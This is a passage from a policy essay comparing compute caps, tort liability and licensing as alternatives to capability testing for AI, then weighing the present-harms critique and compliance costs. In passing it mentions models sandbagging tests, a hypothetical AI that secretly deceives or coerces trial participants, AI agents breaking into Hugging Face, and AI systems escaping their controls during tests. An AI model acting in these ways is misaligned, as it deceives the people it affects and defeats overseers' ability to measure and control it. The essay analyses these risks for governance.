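A voluntary license could itself encourage safety-washing, because a company could submit only its safest product for review and then advertise the state-approved result as proof that it is responsible in general. To help prevent this, Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and that it list what the evaluators left out. The finding would not carry over to the developer, the brand or the next model, so a company that wanted to keep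 scaling would have to earn permission again each time.

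## Compute caps, liability and licensing as alternatives

Even with independent evaluators, a developer's permission to continue would depend on test results. Advocates of structural measures want rules that apply before any results exist. A compute cap limits how much computation developers may use to train a model. Liability makes developers pay for harm their models cause, and licensing requires them to get a government's approval before training or releasing a model. These measures avoid the weaknesses of testing only where applying them doesn't require knowing what a model can do.

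### Capping compute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty built around a compute cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could do smaller ones freely. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility.

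An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they ran and for how long can calculate the number of operations without testing the model. Poor elicitation and sandbagging therefore can't affect whether a run breaks the limit. Peter Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, also co-wrote the argument that tests can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. A government that accepted that argument would adopt roughly this treaty.

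A compute cap still requires someone to choose the limit. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a low limit for their proposed treaty. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about 4 and 5 times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

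In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a looser limit in September 2026. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules and a review process. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that both versions of the bill are in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes, but bills lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs in January.

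Unlike its pause, the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence needs a capability test. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* quotes a summary that defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator applying that definition would face the elicitation problem again, because it would have to find out what a model could do after modification.

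### How a fixed cap erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap has the effect of

10²⁶ × *g*^*t*

operations with today's methods. At a threefold yearly improvement, the same run has the effect of 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations after three years. At sixfold, it has the effect of about 2.2 × 10²⁸.

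The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho and colleagues. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. On that scale, multiplying a model's training compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 0.168 points. Better methods added about 0.297 points a year with compute held fixed, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

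That result depends heavily on the 0.168, which Ho and colleagues got by averaging across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Using only the second generation would give a yearly rate of about 4, and using only the newest would give about 20. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no erosion, to 50.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and reports that published estimates for initial training range from 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

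The last column of the table shows how low the government would have to set the cap after three years to hold developers to the original level.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Effect of a 10²⁶ run after three years | Cap that would hold the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
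| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁹ | 10²³ |
| 20× | MIRI, expected rate | 8 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The higher rates may not apply under a cap. MIRI's estimate measures how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that someone else has already reached. Followers can do this partly by training on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capability with 3 percent of the compute. If a cap kept everyone from building stronger models, followers would have no stronger model to copy.

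Some methods also bring larger gains at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress that researchers credit to new algorithms may therefore have come from using more compute with a few old ones, and a cap would stop that part. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations, so nobody has confirmed the pattern near any proposed cap. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

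A cap that erodes can still slow developers down a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, developers without a cap gain a factor of 15 annually. Developers under a cap would gain only from better methods, and would need about two and a half years to match one year of uncapped progress. If methods improved sixfold a year, they would need a little under two years. These estimates assume that the cap starts at the level developers have already reached and doesn't change how fast they improve their methods.

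Scher and colleagues don't think slowing progress is enough, and would also restrict research on better AI algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone improved efficiency by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of normal progress. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Many people who would accept a limit on data centers would probably reject a limit on what scientists may study, so a compute cap is easier to defend politically without the research restrictions, even though better algorithms would then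 erode it.

A government that chose to lower the compute cap each year would need to know how quickly the cap loses its effect, which researchers estimate from benchmark scores. Those benchmarks measure general ability, so the government would still need tests, but it could do without ones for bioweapons or hacking.

### Liability for a disaster no firm could pay for

Liability leaves the decision to the developer but changes what it stands to lose. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm its product causes no matter how careful it was. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) because AI companies gain from releasing powerful models while other people bear most of the risk. He was answering Matthew van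 der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mainly to fill gaps until regulators could act.

Ordinary damages can't deter the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion releases a model with a 0.2 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $100 million. It would refuse to pay $500 million for a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent four times that much expected harm. In an essay in Noema, Weil adds that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, the firm has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets worse.

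Weil proposes awarding punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly deceives or coerces people into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that releasing a system this untrustworthy carried a 0.2 percent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The jury therefore adds $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

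In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. The $2 billion award meets that goal only if a risky release nearly always leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one release in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion, and if one in 25 did, $50 billion, which is everything the firm in the example owns. If near misses were any rarer, the firm couldn't pay a large enough award. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that the method fails for dangers unlikely to give a warning shot.

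A company might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* as a possible case of Goodhart's law. He would set higher punitive damages for accidents when preventing them would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but a jury would need to know how closely the two risks are connected, and even experts may not know that.

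American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could make this change.

Liability would do little to restrain a government that took over AI development, or a foreign company with no assets where the victims live. Weil thinks tort law can plausibly hold a developer liable if terrorists adapt its published model to build a weapon, but can't if publication merely helps rivals catch up, so that a leading company hurries and releases something dangerous.

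The main federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, doesn't include Weil's punitive damages, judging by published summaries. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* says it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law for harm they cause. A summary by PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that Hawley's AI bills would set back American AI and the economy. The bill gained more cosponsors in March 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics up to mid-June, lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published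 without consent.

### Test results in court

Under a negligence rule, test results can help either side in a lawsuit. If a developer's own test found that a model could write working exploits, a victim could use that result to show that the company knew of the danger. If the test found nothing, the company could present it as proof of reasonable care. A company therefore has some reason to run the tests its competitors run but to avoid much more searching ones, which might produce evidence against it. Weil makes the related complaint that negligence law would only require developers to follow established safety practices and wouldn't push them to find better ones.

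Rules that penalize a high score on a dangerous capability test give companies an incentive to score low. Strict liability removes most of that incentive, because a company must pay for the harm its model causes whatever its tests showed. It therefore gains from learning the truth while it can still fix the model. But a company that could never pay for the worst outcome has little financial reason to test for it.

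Test results would also matter when a jury sets punitive damages. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face resembles Weil's idea of a near miss, since OpenAI's agents did limited damage in a way that suggested they could do more. A court applying his proposal would have to estimate the chance that releasing or running such agents would lead to a catastrophe. If it settled on 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award for a trillion-dollar risk would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate and have to make it before any system has failed. He is right that a jury would know more than a regulator about how this system went wrong, but it still wouldn't know how often that kind of failure leads to catastrophe.

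Weil wants a law requiring developers to carry liability insurance that scales with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. He still supported this requirement in a February 2026 talk, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarizes. Someone would still have to measure those capabilities to set the required coverage. The insurer has a better reason than the developer to measure them well, because it pays if the score is too low, though only up to the policy's limit. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself couldn't release the model, so the insurer would in effect grant or refuse a license.

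### What a license would certify

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, developers would need approval from a federal department before deploying an advanced system. The department would also monitor the system for dangerous capabilities throughout its life and supervise their removal. The June 2026 executive order set up only voluntary vetting.

A licensing official needs a standard for approving or refusing applications. If the standard is that a model must lack certain capabilities, the official has to treat the model's failure on tests as proof that it lacks them, and Barnett and Thiergart think tests are weakest at showing this. Licensing then has the same validity and elicitation problems that critics find in company policies, but it improves the response to test results because a developer can't lawfully ignore a refusal.

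A license can depend on a developer's training methods instead of a capability test. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that developers use only approved methods, perhaps from an official list. This works because the methods are familiar and the runs are smaller than those behind existing models, so officials already have a fair idea of what the runs will produce. Officials would have no such experience with a run larger than any before it.

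A government could also assume that every frontier model is dangerous and license developers based on their precautions, such as defenses against theft. Regulators would then need to test safeguards but not capabilities. But a standard that no developer could meet would amount to a ban, and Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could defend against state-backed hackers in time without nearly pausing.

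The remaining option is to require the developer to prove that its model is safe by means other than testing, such as an understanding of its inner workings. Scher and colleagues, who advocate caps, say that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Weil, who advocates liability, says that no set of rules could ensure safety, short of a global ban on models beyond a certain capability. If both are right, a regulator who demanded proof would grant no licenses for the most capable models, and one who accepted less would probably rely on test results again. Moving the burden of proof to the developer changes what happens when those results are unclear, but it doesn't supply better evidence.

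### Whether testing crowded out the alternatives

Some critics think caps and licensing would have made more progress if the people who worry about AI had not spent their effort on tests. One critic, who had wanted governments to slow AI down directly, argued this when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. He said that most of the field's resources after 2023 went into evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, to develop tests that would trigger conditional commitments, and into jobs at companies and in governments, to write what should happen once they were triggered. When another participant called this overstated, he put the share at around 60 percent of talent and funding.

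Nobody produced figures to check that number, and people disagreed even about the staff of one organization. A METR employee said that only two or three of its current staff had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining. Someone else named 14 who had been around the field for years and would probably be doing related work if they weren't at METR. Both could be right, because they were counting different things. Neither count shows that METR took people away from campaigning for a cap, because researchers who would otherwise have studied how models work would not have been lobbying senators.

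The critic also thought there had been more political support for direct regulation or compute thresholds than for conditional rules. Karnofsky had seen almost no interest in limiting training runs, and replied that the compute thresholds he knew of only triggered reporting duties. His observation doesn't settle the matter, because politicians' support for a measure depends partly on how many people ask for it. If few people campaigned for caps because most were building tests, we would expect low support whichever of them was right.

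Grant records would help show whether testing displaced political campaigning. It did if the same funders cut their support for campaigns as they increased it for evaluations, but not if they mostly brought in new money or moved it from technical research. Researchers could also examine why legislators turned caps down. The critic's case would be much stronger if officials had repeatedly said that company policies or government testing made a cap unnecessary. It would be weaker if they had talked about China and economic growth, which is how Anthropic described the mood in Washington. Comparing countries with and without a government testing institute might also help, though countries that set one up probably differ in other ways.

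The evidence from 2026 does not clearly support either side. Sanders's office justified its bill by pointing to AI systems that had escaped their controls, several of them during tests, and to companies' own statements that they would stop if their models became too hard to operate safely. A researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group also supported the bill. Testing and conditional promises gave the sponsors some of their best arguments, though the critic could answer that the bill came three years late. Support for restrictions has also grown for reasons largely unrelated to either side's case. Landes cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers in the November elections, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, mainly because of worries about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

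Testing plausibly absorbed a large share of the field's effort. The claim that this prevented a compute cap has much less support, since someone would have to show both that the effort would otherwise have gone to campaigning for a cap and that the campaign would have worked.

### Substitutes and complements

A compute cap makes dangerous capability tests less useful if it is set far below the level at which models become dangerous. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, and a government caps training at 10²⁴. Training would have to become 100 times more efficient before a run at the cap could produce a dangerous model. That would take about four years if efficiency improved threefold a year, two and a half years at sixfold, two at tenfold, and one and a half at twentyfold. Until then, testing new models would give the government little useful information.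 After that, it would need the tests again unless it had also stopped research into better methods. If the cap is close to the dangerous level, the government needs tests from the start, because a small error in setting the cap would let a dangerous model through.

Strict liability removes the need for officials to decide which evaluation score triggers which safeguard, but it gives developers and their insurers more to gain from accurate tests. Licensing complements testing wherever the standard concerns what a model can do, and replaces it only where officials approve familiar methods at a familiar scale.

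Tests can also help a government decide to adopt the stricter measure. PauseAI wants countries to use the same benchmarks and agree on common red lines as a step toward a treaty. Barnett and Thiergart think a test can show the latest point at which someone must act, though they warn against waiting until then.

Measures that work well together can still compete for a legislature's time. A government that has just passed a testing law may think it has dealt with the problem. The order in which it adopts measures also determines what developers may do while the tests are still poor. California, New York and Illinois let developers keep scaling while evaluators improve their methods. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the largest training runs first and let them resume once a review process exists.

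## The objection from present harms

Legislators also have limited time and must choose which harms to address. Evaluation-based governance grew out of worry about catastrophes, but AI already harms people on a smaller scale. Hiring software can reject applicants unfairly, fraudsters can use AI to imitate a victim's relatives, companies can replace workers with it, and chatbots can give vulnerable users dangerous advice.

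Critics who start from these harms make four claims about testing for catastrophes:

- it takes money and attention from harms already occurring;
- it lets developers define what counts as safety;
- it examines models in isolation, when harm arises in use;
- it deals with speculative dangers, when researchers can measure present ones.

Critics often make several of these claims at once, but each needs different evidence and could be true even if the others are false.

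### Who makes the four claims

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. This objection became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later, the paper's authors objected in a reply published by DAIR, a research institute founded by one of them, Timnit Gebru. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (DAIR, 2023) called AI's harms "real and present" and urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Margaret Mitchell, another of the paper's authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing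 their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The AI Now Institute, an American policy group, also worries about who sets the agenda. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that people like OpenAI's Sam Altman "position accountability right out into the future", according to the institute's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*. She wanted to discuss faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition instead. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts, found that current evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public or regulators.

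The study also concluded that nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum", because safety depends on the users, the interface and the tools the model can reach. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for education, finance, healthcare and employment. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) had proposed evaluating three layers: what a model can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society once widely used. Dangerous capability tests mostly cover the first layer, though uplift studies partly cover the second.

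In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* claimed that the feared dangers are speculative. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Myers West and Kak, in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, contrast science fiction with the real risks of new technologies. Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), pointed out that many deployed systems harm people because they don't work. A dangerous capability threshold can't catch this kind of harm, because a model that performs poorly gets a low score.

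### Who defines safety

The claim about developers' power is largely correct for the American state laws and the EU's code, which let companies set their own thresholds. But this fault isn't specific to catastrophic risk, since a law that let companies write their own fairness tests would have it too.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's remedies therefore focus more on who has power over testing and releases than on what the tests cover. In 2024 it wanted regulators to be able to block unsafe releases, and suggested requiring more public participation in designing tests. It considered evaluations most workable at the time for exploring which risks deserve attention, less so for investigating a particular model or company, and least for deciding whether a model may go on sale. If-then commitments depend on this last use. The institute still thought the tests were worth developing.

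### Testing a model apart from its use

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups, and the model wrongly rejects 100 in each. Evaluators who tested only the model would find no discrimination. Recruiters then review the rejections and reinstate 60 people from one group but only 20 from the other. The employer has wrongly rejected 4 percent of one group and 8 percent of the other, and evaluators would have to study the recruiters' decisions to discover the disparity.

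Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, extend the argument to deliberate misuse, which is the main concern of dangerous capability tests. A phishing email may contain only a request to open an attachment before a deadline. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model is never given, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, someone making a bioweapon would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

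They still see a use for testing. They want red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. In their view, red teams should stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. The argument counts against using a test to certify a model as safe, but supports the early warning that METR and the British institute say they want to provide.

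The phishing example also fits the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. A model that writes one email has little information about the crime, but an agent that carries out a whole network attack has nearly all of it, although that may not include whether the network's owner has hired someone to test the defenses. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule favoring either one doesn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which they say a model should refuse to produce whatever the context.

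### Does talk of extinction lower concern about present harms?

The most direct test of the diversion claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

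One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

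The table shows the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms. The researchers adjusted the P values because they tested many hypotheses, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
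| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, the effects should be negative, but only one is, and it narrowly misses significance. Study 3 measured the same rating and found a small increase. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among those participants. But half of the people in Study 2 were British, and nobody repeated the experiment in Britain.

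Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and treats the result as refuting the diversion claim in general.

That is too strong, because Crawford and Calo were writing about researchers, and "Stochastic Parrots" discusses regulators. An agency can't assign the same employee to two problems full time, even though a person can become more worried about both at once. The experiments measured opinions after a single reading and didn't follow any budget or bill. Study 2 asked about support for AI policies, but the published article reports only the three ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)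 notes the same limitation and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses the causal claim behind the diversion argument. Critics point out that talk of extinction coincided with a rush of investment in AI and with company executives becoming prominent in policy debates. But ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the worry, and more investment would not necessarily reduce work on present harms. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from those harms, and that warnings about extinction could do the same if they explicitly play those harms down.

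Campaigners against catastrophic risk may win more public support if they also talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organizations, report that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilization, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

### Britain narrows its institute's remit

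A change in the UK AI Security Institute's remit comes closer to evidence about institutions. Rishi Sunak, whose government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, said it would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

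In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with them. Kyle (2025) answered part of this ten days later in a letter to a parliamentary committee, saying his department was addressing bias through other programs, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge.

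The institute's new remit also included present harms, though the change looks like diversion because an official body kept its tests for catastrophic risks and dropped a present harm. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work on AI-generated images of child abuse among other crimes. The government had moved from present harms that fall under equality and free expression to ones that fall under policing. Its stated reasons were national security, crime and economic growth, not extinction.

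It is also unclear how much work on bias the institute gave up. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that societal risks were only part of the original institute's focus. Measuring the loss would require comparing what the institute spent on bias before the change with what the department's other programs spent on it afterward.

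Total budgets don't show whether the money spent on this testing would otherwise have gone to enforcing discrimination law. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* put the British institute's government backing at £360 million, while Mint's *AI oversight* gave £240 million in 2025 and about £66 million a year. Both put its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, far less than Britain spends.

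In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) objected to the renaming without mentioning bias. She warned that superficial scrutiny in the name of security could clear AI for military use before it was ready, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day.

By 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was focusing on enforcement. Its July report, summarized in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praised the government testers' technical skill but found their work disconnected from regulatory action. The report called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed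 both catastrophic risks and present harms in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which covers safety evidence before release, a power to stop dangerous work, redress for victims and digital rights. Attention to catastrophe evidently didn't keep the committee from considering present harms, though writing a report takes far fewer resources than enforcing a law.

### Harms that belong to both camps

Defenders reply that present and catastrophic harms now overlap more than they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malicious use, such as cyberattacks, among the harms AI is already causing. AI agents also broke into real organizations' systems in 2026. The House of Lords had earlier warned policymakers not to be distracted by exaggerated fears for human existence, but it counted cyberattacks among the near-term risks, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent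 cultural imposition* recounts. A hacking test therefore gives information about a harm that both sides recognize.

This reply doesn't apply to every category. A better hacking test doesn't help an applicant rejected by biased software, and evidence that AI helps hackers isn't evidence that it will help someone make a pandemic virus.

The methods used to evaluate dangerous capabilities can also be used to study present harms. Researchers could use the design of the laboratory trial with novices to test whether a model makes fraudsters more productive, or whether welfare officials treat claimants less equally when a model advises them. The AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which are relevant to misinformation as well as to more extreme risks. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants one set of rules to cover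 both models that start sexual conversations with children and models that help people make bioweapons.

But a test before release can't replace evidence from use. In the hiring example, no one can observe how recruiters use the model until an employer buys it. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted evaluations to be used alongside incident reporting and monitoring of products already on the market. Reporting and monitoring need different staff and access from evaluations, so sharing methods reduces the competition for money but doesn't end it.

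### Facts and values

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers could investigate. Budget records would show whether agencies had moved money away from present harms, and studies of deployed models would show how well pre-release tests predict harm. The probability of a catastrophe is also a factual question, though a much harder one. Suppose biased software wrongs 100,000 people every year, and AI might cause a disaster that kills 100 million. The expected toll of the disaster is 100,000 deaths a year if its yearly chance is one in 1,000, but 100 if the chance is one in a million. People with the same values would set very different priorities depending on which probability they believed.

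Critics are right that nobody can measure that probability as they would measure a wrongful rejection rate. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* adds that a threat always about to arrive creates urgency but can't be disproved, which suits people with a stake in the AI business. Capability evaluations make part of the claim testable, since evaluators can observe whether a model can complete a simulated network attack. Whether such abilities will lead to mass deaths remains speculative. Defenders also think waiting for certainty is dangerous. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of premises, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial delay safety work.

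Other disagreements would remain even with better data. Two people could accept the same probabilities and still disagree about whether a definite injustice to people alive now should take priority over a small chance of a much larger disaster. They could also disagree about whether it matters that present harms often fall on people with little power, which was Mitchell's point about privilege. An evaluator who decides which dangers to test for takes a position on these questions, and the people most exposed to AI's present harms rarely have a say in the choice.

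## Compliance costs, market entry and regulatory capture

Critics concerned with present harms object that testing for catastrophes takes resources from other public work. Business groups object to the burden on companies, and they often combine three complaints. They say that testing mandates cost more than they return, that the fixed costs keep small firms out of the market, and that large developers shape the mandates to their own advantage. Evidence for one complaint does little to support the others, because an expensive law could still be worth its price, and the large developers a law is meant to restrain could benefit from it even if it costs little.

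### What testing costs

Running a model through a test can be cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at the British institute's simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens each, would cost $10,000. People and materials cost much more. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, cost $1.9 million. For a hacking test built on 20 unpublished software flaws, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A developer that ran two such trials and one such hacking test every year would spend roughly $5 million to $6 million, not counting permanent testing staff. None of the American state laws requires either kind of test, so this figure is closer to the cost of thorough testing than of legal compliance.

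The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of a California bill to register AI auditors, reports that the responsible agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. This estimate covers the state's costs, not developers' costs. The bill let the agency charge auditors for its reasonable administrative costs. If 50 auditors enrolled and covered the full amount, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could absorb that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. Developers would presumably pay some of it through higher audit prices.

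Opponents of that bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce, warned that audits would be costly and inconsistent. The California Board of Accountancy also expected audit costs to vary considerably. The board does not sell AI models, but as a regulator of accountants it had its own interest in who oversees auditors.

Delaying a release can cost more than testing the model. If a new model would earn a company $100 million a month, waiting a month for an outside evaluation would cost over 50 times as much as the laboratory trial. But a company can run many tests while it prepares the release, and a law that only requires it to publish its results need not delay the release.

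Whether testing is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. California's SB 53 covers risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose ten companies each spend $5 million a year on testing, or $50 million in total. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, testing breaks even only if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by 5 percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points is enough.

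People who disagree about the size of the danger will also disagree about the value of testing, even if they agree on its cost. The objection to that cost is strongest where nobody acts on the results, because even an inexpensive test prevents no harm if it changes no decision.

### Fixed costs and small firms

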